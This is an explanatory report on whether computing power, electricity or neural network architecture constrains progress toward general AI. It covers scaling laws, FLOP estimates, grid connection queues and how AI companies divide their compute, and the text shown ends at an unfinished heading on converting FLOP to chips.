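# Computing power, electricity and neural network architecture as limits on progress toward general AI

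## The claim and the quantities behind it

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) need processors, electricity to run them, data for their systems to learn from, and methods for turning these into capable systems. A common view holds that progress toward general AI depends on how fast companies can add processing power and find electricity for it, and on whether they have the right design of neural network, the kind of program behind nearly all current AI. Data, on this view, is not the scarce input. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, has argued the point about electricity since 2024.

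General AI, which many writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), here means an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Definitions differ because writers disagree about which tasks count and which people to measure against. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses the median human's performance on most cognitive tasks. *AI in 2030* (2025), from the research institute Epoch AI, sets a much higher bar, requiring the performance of a skilled human on any cognitive task. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as its standard and scores ten areas of ability, such as reasoning and memory. On that scale, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. A forecast of how many years electricity will delay general AI means little unless the forecaster says which definition applies.

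### Three claims in one

In its strongest form, the claim is that compute, electricity and architecture determine the pace of progress toward general AI, and that training data limits progress less than any of the three. Compute is the processing power that developers use for AI. Architecture is the design of a neural network, including which operations it performs and how they connect. A bottleneck is the input whose shortage limits overall progress, so that adding more of the other inputs would help little.

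Epoch AI, whose report Google DeepMind commissioned, gives two reasons for ranking compute ahead of data. Developers of general-purpose language models could keep scaling up their models for at least a few more years using existing public text and other material such as images. They can also use compute to produce data, by having a model generate worked solutions for later training. To the extent that this works, developers who run short of data will need more compute.

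Electricity matters to AI because chips need it, so a claim that electricity limits AI is a claim about why compute is scarce. A shortage of compute would not prove that claim, because factories might be unable to make enough chips even when there is power to spare. Epoch AI counts a shortage of chips or energy among the more credible reasons for a slowdown, but expects growth to continue to 2030.

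If general AI needs an architecture that nobody has found, more chips and electricity for the present one will not produce it. Genewein and colleagues list three separate possible bottlenecks: too little data, too few economic and natural resources, and a neural network approach that cannot reach the goal. They report a relatively broad consensus that today's standard recipe is insufficient for human-level AI, though they expect some of what is missing to come from additions to it. Epoch AI links architecture to computing power by arguing that the most useful new methods have been those that let developers use more compute. It names this as a key uncertainty in its own forecast.

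### How a neural network learns and runs

A neural network passes information through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a numerical strength. These strengths, together with a smaller set of similar numbers, are the network's parameters, and they are set by training rather than by hand.

A large language model reads and writes text in tokens, units that average a little less than a word. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, converted about 16 billion words of web text into 23 billion tokens, or roughly 1.4 tokens per word. The ratio varies with the language and how the text is split.

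Training starts with random parameters. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training software compares this prediction with the actual next token, works backwards through the layers to calculate how each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts each one slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. This process, called pre-training, repeats over trillions of tokens. It takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised processors, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). In post-training, developers may train the model further on chosen examples, or let it attempt tasks and reward the good attempts, a method called reinforcement learning.

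Inference is the use of a trained model. The model generates its answer one token at a time, each time processing the text so far. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so a hard question may require many times as many tokens as the answer itself. Developers can therefore get better answers by using more inference compute, without changing the model's parameters, and this extra compute competes with training for chips and electricity.

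The developer chooses the architecture before any of this begins. Most leading models use the transformer, introduced in 2017. Its central operation, attention, gives more weight to the parts of the input that matter most for the token being processed. For instance, attention can connect a pronoun in a long sentence to the noun it stands for.

Many recent transformer networks also contain a large number of sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few. Kimi K3, an open-weight model announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), it activates 16 of its 896 experts at a time and uses only 104 billion parameters to process each token.

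### Counting the operations

The usual unit for compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that training compute is a total, not a rate per second. The two are easy to confuse because chip makers quote speeds in FLOP per second, often with nearly the same abbreviation.

For a language model in which every parameter works on every token, a short rule gives the total:

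training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Kaplan and colleagues derive the factor of six by counting operations per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as much computation, which adds four more. The rule leaves out some smaller computations, including the part of attention that grows with the length of the text.

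For a model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, the rule gives 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^25 FLOP. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a training budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Meta's model with 405 billion parameters. Under the same rule, that budget and size imply about 15.6 trillion training tokens.

How good is the approximation? Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, provide the numbers for a check. DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, took 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, and the rule gives 5.0 × 10^23, about an eighth too low. They then spent the same budget on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Here the rule gives 5.9 × 10^23, which is 2% too high. Errors of this size hardly matter when the models under comparison differ by factors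 of ten or a hundred. (Chinchilla was also the better model, so the split between parameters and tokens matters as well as the total.)

Using the wrong parameter count in the rule causes a much bigger error. For a model with experts, the rule should include only the active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026) calculates 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP for Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and 17 trillion training tokens. Using the full 400 billion would give a figure about 31 times too high. A headline figure of a trillion parameters is therefore a poor guide to compute without the active count, and the worked example above holds only if all trillion parameters are active.

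Computation for reinforcement learning has to be counted separately, because the model must first generate the text it learns from. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one forward pass to generate the text, another through a reference copy of the model, and the usual computation for training on the result. If the model and its reference copy are the same size, the total is about ten operations per parameter per token, compared with six for ordinary training.

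Inference uses only the forward pass, so it takes about two FLOP per parameter per token. The trillion-parameter model in the example would use 2 × 10^12 FLOP per token, and it would have to process 45 trillion tokens after training for its inference compute to equal its training compute. Epoch AI expects the two totals to be roughly comparable over a typical model's lifetime.

### What a scaling law predicts

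A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, training data and training compute. This error, called the loss, is higher when the model gives a lower probability to the token that actually comes next.

Kaplan and colleagues trained many models and found that the loss falls as a power law in both parameters and compute. Each doubling of the parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95. For compute used optimally, the fitted exponent is 0.050, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. Much of the interest in chips and power stations follows from these steady returns and the large increases in compute they require.

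These power laws come with a condition, which is that the other inputs must not be holding the model back. The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to more than 400 training runs makes the condition visible:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimated from their runs. The second term is the penalty for a network of limited size, and the third is the penalty for limited training text. A developer who keeps enlarging the network on the same text shrinks the second term toward zero but leaves the third unchanged. Data is then the bottleneck, and using more compute to enlarge the network barely lowers the loss. Scaling cannot bring the loss below E, which represents the unpredictability of language itself.

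The formula has no term for architecture because the researchers held it more or less fixed. Kaplan and colleagues did vary the proportions of their networks, making them deeper and narrower or shallower and wider, and the loss changed by only a few percent. But those networks were all transformers, so the result does not show how a quite different design would perform with the same compute.

The formula predicts a model's loss, which is different from its ability. A model with a slightly lower loss may be much better at writing software or no better at all. Even Epoch AI, which relies on scaling more than most forecasters do, considers it unclear how much more scaling general AI would need.

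### From the chip factory to the power station

Every FLOP happens on a chip. An AI chip, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU, needs high-bandwidth memory, a stack of memory chips that sits beside the processor and feeds it data fast enough to keep it busy. A manufacturing step called advanced packaging joins the processor and memory into one unit. Builders then install thousands of these units in a data centre, with networking to link them and cooling to remove heat. A shortage at any of these stages limits compute, even if the others have spare capacity.

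The data centre in turn needs electricity. Power is the rate at which it uses energy. One gigawatt (GW) is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor, and Epoch AI expects the largest training runs of 2030 to need several times that if trends hold. Energy is power multiplied by time, so one gigawatt for a full year is 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh).

A training run that draws 0.2 GW for 100 days uses 0.48 TWh. Running half as many chips for 200 days would use about the same energy but draw half the power. Disputes over AI's electricity often confuse energy with power. A country may generate ample energy over a year and still have no single site that can deliver another gigawatt on a winter evening, when demand is high. Terawatt-hours measure how much AI adds to a nation's consumption, but whether a particular data centre can switch on its chips depends on how many gigawatts it can get and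 when.

Most data centres get their power from the public grid, which requires a grid connection, meaning the approval and equipment needed to join it. Some generate electricity on site instead. *Electrical transformers could be a giant bottleneck waiting for the AI industry* (Sloan, 2024) explains that transformers at the generating end of the grid raise the voltage so that power can travel hundreds of miles. Transformers at the receiving end lower it, because the high voltage would destroy equipment and could kill people. Without these transformers, a data centre that relies on the grid cannot run, even if it has chips, a building and a willing power company.

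At an industry conference in 2024, Elon Musk joked that "you need transformers to run transformers", as quoted in New Atlas' *Elon Musk*. The first word refers to electrical equipment that changes voltage, and the second to a neural network design. He meant that the language models of the day could not run without equipment to bring the voltage down from the hundreds of kilovolts on a power line to the few volts a chip can use.

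## How to tell which input is the bottleneck

Suppose a data centre has 100,000 AI chips but only enough electricity to run 60,000 of them. Electricity is the bottleneck, because more of it would let the centre run its idle chips, whereas adding chips would not increase its output. If the power supply grew by two thirds, every chip would be running and chips would become the bottleneck.

An input is the bottleneck if one more unit of it would add more to progress than one more unit of any other input. Neither its price nor the quantity in use is enough to identify it. Electricity, for example, could be a small part of a company's budget and still delay everything else.

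Economists compare inputs in percentages because chips and gigawatts are different units. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI might speed up AI research, uses the elasticity of an output to an input, which is the percentage change in the output when that input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. In the data centre with 40,000 idle chips, the elasticity is one for electricity and zero for chips. Most real cases fall between these extremes, and a company would weigh the gain from 1% more of each input against the cost of buying it.

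### Fixed proportions and substitutes

On any given day, chips and electricity work in fixed proportions, because each chip needs a certain amount of power and extra chips cannot make up for a shortage of it. Over a few years, a company short of electricity can change the proportions by replacing old chips with ones that do more work per watt, or by wasting less power. Cawley (2026), in *Data centers use as little as 60% of power consumed*, reports Nvidia's claim that some data centres put only 60% of their power into AI work and lose 10% to failures and restarts. Without those failures and restarts, such a site would do about a sixth more work with the same supply.

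The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how readily one input replaces another. If σ is 0.5, a 10% rise in the price of electricity relative to chips leads buyers to use about 5% less electricity per chip. Biddle (2020), in *The Origins of the CES Production Function*, traces the standard formula to a 1961 paper by Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow. For two inputs with equal weight, it is:

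Y = (½C^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Output (Y), chips (C) and electricity (E) all start at 1, then chips double while electricity stays the same. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and output rises to 1/(½ × ½ + ½ × 1), or 1.33. As σ approaches 1, the formula approaches the square root of C × E, which gives 1.41. As σ approaches 0, it approaches the smaller of C and E, so output stays at 1 because the inputs work in fixed proportions.

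| Elasticity of substitution | Gain from twice the chips | Gain from four times the chips | Gain from unlimited chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 60% | 100% |
| 1 | 41% | 100% | no limit |

The gap between 33% and 41% widens quickly as one input grows, because whenever σ is below 1, the other input limits how much output can rise. The scarcer input also matters more as the imbalance grows. With σ at 0.5, 1% more of either input initially adds 0.5% to output. After the chips have doubled, 1% more electricity adds 0.67%, and 1% more chips adds only 0.33%.

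Cunningham and colleagues give an example from AI research with the same mathematical form as the middle row. In their example, training a model involves two necessary processes, each taking half the compute, and AI helps researchers improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no compute, the other would still need its half, so the same compute could do at most twice as much. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, applies similar reasoning to whole economies, where, for example, computers invert matrices very quickly but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

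Finding the right values for the formula is harder than applying it. Estimates of σ for AI research are inconclusive, and a value that fits small changes in the inputs may be badly wrong when one input grows a hundredfold.

### Five tests

Nobody can give the world 1% more electricity, hold everything else fixed and watch what happens to AI. The evidence has to be indirect, and most of it answers one of five questions:

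1. Which input lies unused while it waits for another?
2. Which input's price has risen most?
3. How much extra do buyers pay to get an input sooner?
4. How long does new supply take?
5. How do companies or countries fare when they have one input and lack another?

Unused stock is the most direct evidence of the five. If a company has a warehouse full of chips that are idle only because it lacks the power to run them, power is its bottleneck at that time. Nieboer, an energy analyst, argued in *The Goal* (2026), a note on the data centre boom, that a true power shortage would leave chips stranded in warehouses, and reported seeing none. In October 2026, IBTimes UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On* relayed a report of such a case.

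But a buyer who fears a chip shortage will order early and store the chips, so some stock is a normal precaution. The chips may also be waiting for something besides electricity, such as finished buildings, which Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, complained of lacking, according to TechRadar. Empty warehouses are also weaker evidence than Nieboer suggests, because a company that knows it will have no power next year can order fewer chips. A power shortage that everyone foresaw would therefore leave no stockpile.

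Prices cover more of the market than anecdotes about warehouses do. Nieboer points out that owners of old AI chips are renting them out again at more than the original rates. The argument is that if electricity were the bottleneck, owners would retire those chips or charge less for them, since newer ones do more with each watt. The higher rates are decent evidence that new chips are hard to get, but weaker evidence that power is plentiful. A customer who rents a running chip also pays for the electricity and the building, so a shortage of any of the three would push up the rent.

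To tell whether chips or electricity is the bottleneck, one could compare the price of an uninstalled chip with the price of a site that has power but no chips. Nieboer puts the price of land at $75,000 an acre raw and $1.67 million an acre with a working electricity supply. This gap does not prove that power is scarce, because much of it may cover the cost of parcels that fail to get approval. Only 5% of the parcels that enter the approval process end up with power, and 5% of $1.67 million is about $84,000, close to the price of raw land. A shortage can also leave prices unchanged. Where a regulator keeps the charge for a grid connection low, the shortage lengthens the queue instead.

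The extra amount buyers will pay for speed shows how much a delay costs them. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) estimate in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* that a private power plant for a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $5 billion, and that selling access to AI models from that data centre can bring in $100 billion a year. On those figures, paying double for the plant costs an extra $5 billion, while opening a month late loses more than $8 billion in revenue.

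The result depends heavily on the revenue figure. SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published the article, had earlier put the revenue of an AI cloud, which rents out computing power, at $10–12 billion per gigawatt a year. At that rate, the extra $5 billion would equal five or six months of revenue, so paying it makes sense only to avoid a longer delay. In August 2026 SemiAnalysis reported rents of up to $50 billion per gigawatt a year for large amounts of compute available soon.

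A high premium for getting electricity sooner shows that buyers are short of time, but not that a lack of power is stopping them. If paying double brings the power when they need it, electricity is a bottleneck only for companies that can't afford the extra expense. It becomes a bottleneck for everyone when no price will bring it in time.

Lead times help to show how long a shortage could last. According to Nieboer, a heavy-duty gas turbine ordered now from GE Vernova, one of the main makers, arrives in 2031, while smaller engines and fuel cells often take 18 to 24 months. The relevant lead time is that of the fastest adequate source. Nieboer estimates that makers of the faster kinds of equipment can produce about 25 GW a year, against roughly 7.5 GW a year of new data centres. If so, generating equipment as a whole is not the bottleneck, though permits, fuel or delivery to the right site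 may be. Long lead times cause shortages when demand grows faster than buyers and suppliers expected. If buyers foresee the demand, they can order a power station early enough, even if it takes five years to build.

The last test compares countries or companies that have different inputs. A visiting analyst told Fortune (2025) that people in China's AI industry treat the supply of energy as a given. If that is so and China still falls behind in compute, electricity cannot be what holds it back. Electricity may still hold back the United States, because two countries can have different bottlenecks. Countries also differ in money, skills and trade restrictions, and there are too few of them to separate these effects. Comparing two similar companies, one of which got its power a year before the other, would be more convincing.

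### What the shortage limits

A shortage can slow growth without stopping it. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the power capacity of the world's AI data centres at about 30 GW at the end of 2025. If builders could add only 10 GW a year, capacity would grow by 33% in the first year, 25% in the second and 20% in the third, and it would take 27 years to reach ten times the starting level. If capacity doubled every year, it would take a little over three years.

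Under the scaling laws, each further drop in a model's error requires multiplying compute. Unless chips or methods became efficient enough to compensate, adding a fixed amount of compute each year would make progress slower and slower, though it would never stop.

A ceiling differs from a bottleneck because no amount of further work can raise it. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. If kernels now run at 50% of the possible efficiency, the most that better ones could do is double the speed.

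Many published limits apply to a particular date. A limit for 2030 may be much higher by 2033, so reaching it would delay progress rather than end it. To judge whether scaling could continue to 2030, Epoch AI estimated the supply of each input and the largest training run it would allow. It assumed that a run could last two to nine months and that one company could gather 10% to 40% of the power or chips available for such a run. The bottleneck is the input that allows the smallest run. This treats the inputs as if they worked in fixed proportions.

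A shortage can also limit the service a company sells without limiting how capable its next model will be. Cunningham and colleagues list three kinds of compute whose shortage could hold back better models: compute for training, for experiments, and for running AI systems that help with the research. Running models for customers is a different use of the same chips. A company that caps how much customers can use a model is short of inference compute. Its next training run may still be on schedule, because the company can give training the chips it needs and turn customers away.

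At $100 billion of annual revenue per gigawatt, a company that sets aside half a gigawatt for research gives up $50 billion a year. A shortage of capacity for serving customers can therefore reduce the capacity left for research, though income from customers also helps pay for more chips. The amounts buyers offer for early power mostly reflect the money they can make from customers, so they are much weaker evidence of how fast models would improve if the power arrived sooner.

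### Announced, queued and built

Estimates of scarcity often go wrong because of what they count. For data centres with on-site power, Holbrook and colleagues distinguish hundreds of gigawatts of speculative announcements from 75 GW of binding equipment orders. They expect on-site plants to power only about 3 GW of working US data centre capacity by the end of 2026. Someone who relied on the announcements would conclude that the power problem is over if they counted them as supply, or that it is hopeless if they counted them as demand.

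Analysts can also make the opposite mistake and read too much into disappointing news. Wilkins (2026), in *Almost Half of US Data Centers That Were Supposed to Open*, repeated Bloomberg's report that about half of the US data centres due in 2026 would be delayed or cancelled. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, reject the claim and urge analysts to check individual filings. Whatever the right number is, a total that combines delays with cancellations counts a site that opens two months late the same as one that never opens.

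Britain's grid queue illustrates how plans can outrun real demand. Ofgem's *Our response to the recent surge in demand connection applications* (2025), a letter from the energy regulator, reports that the queue of projects wanting to draw power grew from 41 GW in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025. These are contracted offers, which are firmer than enquiries. Nearly all the growth was on the high-voltage transmission network, where the total rose from 17 GW to 97 GW. According to the letter, the volume exceeds even the most ambitious forecasts of demand.

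Data centres account for about 73 GW of the queue, in about 315 projects, according to Ofgem's *Curate* (2026), a consultation on reforming it. Great Britain's peak demand is 45 GW. Ofgem calculates that building all these data centres would cost £693 billion, and cites a Bloomberg estimate that the four largest technology companies would spend about $650 billion on AI infrastructure worldwide in 2026. Most of the queue therefore cannot be a serious forecast of what Britain will build in the next few years.

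Incentives explain much of the excess. Joining the queue costs little more than the administration and technical studies, and land becomes far more valuable once it has planning permission and a grid connection. Developers also hold several requests at once, in case one fails. A company that wants a single 500 MW data centre and applies in three places adds 1.5 GW to the queue but at most 0.5 GW to demand. Relatively few of the companies in the queue would use the computing power themselves. Many developers plan to sell their sites and need only one or two to succeed. Ofgem also found that at least 9 GW of the data centres in the transmission queue had started out as requests to connect batteries.

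Speculative projects inflate demand on paper, but the shortage is still real. They hold places in the queue and network planners have to allow for them, so viable projects behind them wait longer. The remedy includes a better queue as well as more power stations.

Ofgem proposes that data centres above 40 MW put up a returnable security of roughly £237,500 to £712,500 per megawatt, which they would lose if they dropped out. For a 100 MW project, that is £24 million to £71 million. The capacity still in the queue after such a charge would be a much better measure of demand than the 125 GW figure. According to Nieboer, Texas has tried a lower charge of $50,000 per megawatt, with 80% forfeited on withdrawal.

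### Who names the shortage

Executives are often the most quotable source on what is scarce, but they usually have something to sell or to ask for. Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid* cites the heads of Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, who all name power as the limit. They are well placed to know, but Nvidia sells chips, and customers who believe power is scarce have a reason to pay more for the chips that do the most work per watt. OpenAI has urged the US government to expand electricity generation, so it gains from describing electricity as the obstacle. SemiAnalysis describes the energy market as desperately short, and it sells data on that market.

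A claim the speaker profits from is still evidence, but it should count for less than a binding order or a deposit that the buyer stands to lose. Views that do not serve a speaker's business deserve more weight. Epoch AI sells neither chips nor electricity, and its researchers argued in December 2025 that power was less of a bottleneck than people thought. Nieboer, whose note was published through an energy research business, concluded that chips were the bottleneck in 2026, but expected that to change as chip factories expanded and sites with usable power became harder to deliver.

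## How much computing power AI progress uses

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. It estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or about 24 times as much.

The two models roughly fit a long trend. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard last updated in November, reports that compute for leading language models has grown five times a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The plausible range is four to six times a year, and a longer series starting in 2010 gives four to five. Over five years, growth of four times a year multiplies compute by about 1,000, while growth of five times a year multiplies it by about 3,100. Epoch AI notes that mobile phone adoption, by comparison, only doubled each year at its fastest.

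Companies get this growth from more chips, better chips and longer training runs, and they can't lengthen runs much further. Epoch AI finds that leading runs have become 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and argues that a run of more than about nine months makes little economic sense, partly because methods improve while the run is under way. On that trend, runs would reach nine months around 2027. If they then stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth would fall from five times a year to about 3.6 times.

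The fivefold growth rate is well established up to early 2025, but after that it is more of an extrapolation than the dashboard suggests. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, and it was barely larger than Grok 3, which came out in February 2025 and took an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. If the trend had continued from Grok 4, somebody would have trained a model with almost 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026. Such a run may well exist, since companies disclose little and their stocks of chips have grown enormously. But there is also some evidence of a pause. OpenAI used to increase training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT, but Epoch AI found that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5.

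Training runs have also grown faster than the supply of chips. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing by 2.5 times a year, so the largest runs take a rising share of the total. In 2025, a leading run used about 2.5% of installed capacity while it lasted. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* argues that the top laboratories may take a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth would depend on how fast the industry can make chips.

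### Estimating what companies do not publish

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents the methods behind its database of models, describes three ways to estimate how much computation a training run used when the developer has not disclosed it. The preferred method is to count the operations, using the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token or a more detailed version of it. This requires the number of active parameters and the amount of training data, which many companies now keep secret.

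A second method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × seconds × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's theoretical speed that a training run achieves. Large runs typically reach 30% to 50%, because chips lose time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. The compute used to train Meta's Llama 3.1 is known from the first method, so it can be used to check this range. The model was trained on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 72 days, and an H100 can perform 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At full speed, the chips would have performed 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The actual total was 3.8 × 10^25, which implies a utilisation of 39%.

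When a company reveals neither a model's design nor the hardware, Epoch AI estimates the model's compute by comparing its test scores with those of models whose compute is known. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was too high by a factor of 4.6.

The methods give different estimates for GPT-4.5. The estimate based on its test scores is 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. In a separate estimate of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI assumed that GPT-4.5 trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 30% to 50% utilisation, that gives between 9 × 10^25 and 7 × 10^26 FLOP, so even the low end is above the estimate from the scores. One would expect the score-based method to give too low an estimate for a model that performed poorly for its size, because the method treats a mediocre score as evidence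 of a small training run.

Epoch AI says its least certain estimates are accurate to within a factor of about 30 in either direction. It gives GPT-4 as an example, because the details of its hardware came from second-hand reports. Errors that large make it pointless to rank two similar models by compute, but they matter less for a trend that covers many models and a ten-thousandfold increase. For example, if the latest point in a six-year trend were wrong by a factor of three, a growth rate of five times a year would change to about 4.2 or 6 times a year.

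### Three uses for the same chips

An AI company uses its chips for the training runs that produce its released models, for research and for serving users. Research compute goes to experiments, trial versions that the company never releases and generating synthetic data, while inference compute runs the models for users. Much of the hardware can do all three jobs. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, tells investors that it runs its compute as one shared pool.

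Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew from the equivalent of 103,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. It estimates that Google DeepMind had about 1.6 million by then and Anthropic about 1.2 million, though the uncertainty ranges overlap.

The best evidence on how companies divide their compute comes from what they spend on it:

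| Company and period | Research and training | Serving users |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion (74%) | $1.8 billion (26%) |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion (60%) | $2.7 billion (40%) |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.9 billion (66%) | at most $3.0 billion (34%) |

The rows are not equally reliable. Epoch AI took the first from press reports about documents that OpenAI had shown to investors before the year was over, and had to guess how OpenAI spreads its research costs over time. The figures for Anthropic in 2025 also come from press reports of company projections. The last row is more reliable because it is based on the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, although the split is partly an estimate from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes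 to R&D* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports the same total of $8.95 billion for compute and infrastructure.

OpenAI's compute spending shifted toward serving users, while Anthropic's shifted away from it. Serving paying customers accounted for at most 44% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2025 and at most 27% a year later, even though its revenue had grown fourteenfold. Anthropic reports that customers consistently wanted more than it could supply, so it seems to have protected research and training while turning away some demand.

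*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared OpenAI with two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish accounts because they listed their shares. Final training runs, which produce the models people eventually use, took 9.6% of research and training compute spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. Final runs took a minority of spending at all three companies, even though OpenAI spent more than twenty times as much as either of the others.

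Denain and Wu expected companies that follow the leaders to need fewer experiments, because they can copy what works. MiniMax fits that expectation but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question. Their percentages are also shares of cost, not of computing operations. Experiments use chips less fully than a carefully planned final run does, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations than of the cost.

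These results weaken any direct inference from the size of the largest training run to the pace of progress. At OpenAI in 2024, final runs took about 7% of all compute spending. Such a company could cut experiments and make its next run several times larger without buying more chips, but it would then have fewer new ideas to use in the run after that.

### Reinforcement learning and long reasoning

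Before late 2024, most of the work of making a language model was pre-training on existing text. Reinforcement learning involves a lot of inference, because the model generates every attempt itself.

A chip generates text more slowly than it processes existing text. In pre-training, the whole text already exists, so the chip can process thousands of tokens together. When a model generates text, each token depends on the one before, and the chip must fetch the parameters from memory again for every step. Generating many attempts in parallel lets them share each fetch, but the processor is still idle much of the time. Denain and Wu therefore assume a much lower utilisation for reinforcement learning than for pre-training.

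Low utilisation during text generation can add a lot of chip time. Under the count given earlier, reinforcement learning takes about ten operations per parameter per token, two of which are for generating the text. If generation runs at 5% utilisation and everything else at 35%, generation accounts for a fifth of the operations but almost two thirds of the chip time. These utilisation figures are only illustrative, but a gap like this can lead a company to spend most of a training budget on inference.

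Reasoning models also increase the demand for computing power when they are in use. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before a 500-token answer needs about 21 times the inference compute of a model of the same size that answers without reasoning first. Bengio and colleagues report that the extra compute brings particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science.

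Agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, use even more computing power. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in 2026 that 10 to 20 million people were using agents, compared with about a billion using ChatGPT, and that the world would not have enough computing power to meet demand. Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI's Plan To Win* notes that OpenAI was raising money to build data centres at the time, so he had a reason to expect a shortage. Better efficiency will absorb some of the growth in demand. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while the raw computing power behind it grew 2.6 times.

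Agents also make it harder to separate research from inference. According to the same collection, OpenAI's own researchers were doubling their use of coding agents roughly every month in the autumn of 2026. A company may count that use as research, although the chips are running inference, as they do for customers.

### Does more compute cause better performance?

Scaling laws are the cleanest evidence that more computing power improves AI models, because researchers change the compute within a family of similar models and so know what caused the difference in results. But these laws describe the models' error in predicting text, not their ability.

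Comparisons between finished models are closer to what people care about but harder to interpret. A model from 2025 used more compute than one from 2022, but it also had better methods, better data and more experienced developers. When Epoch AI estimates compute from test scores, it reduces this problem by using only models whose methods were about as efficient as those of Llama 3 or better. Scores predicted compute to within a factor of 2.2 on average, across models whose compute differed by a factor of about 50. This correlation is strong, but it doesn't prove that more compute caused the higher scores.

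The company with the largest training run does not always get the best model. OpenAI built GPT-4.5 mainly by scaling up pre-training, and many people found it disappointing. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You of Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. GPT-5 then did better with less training compute. But GPT-5 also had far more reinforcement learning than GPT-4.5, so the comparison doesn't show that pre-training compute had stopped helping.

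Compute may help most when developers have found a good way to use it. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. Reinforcement learning was a new method that made extra inference compute much more useful. Epoch AI reports that adding compute to reinforcement learning also brings steady gains. Reasoning models are therefore evidence both for the view that new ideas drive progress and for the view that more compute does.

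Some tasks show no gain from scaling for years. In September 2025, Epoch AI gave the example of proving a substantial new mathematical theorem without human help. By August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, AI was credited with a substantial contribution to the research in 6% of new mathematics preprints. Years without improvement on such a task are therefore poor evidence that more compute will never help, although we can't tell from this change how much of the improvement came from compute.

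Where more compute helps, its returns diminish, because each equal percentage cut in error requires multiplying compute by the same factor. With the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues fitted, multiplying compute by five every year lowers the error by about 8% a year. A company that instead added its starting amount of compute again every year would cut its error by 3.4% in the first year, 2% in the second and 1.4% in the third. Better methods can offset these diminishing returns, as discussed in the section on architecture.

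### From FLOP to chips

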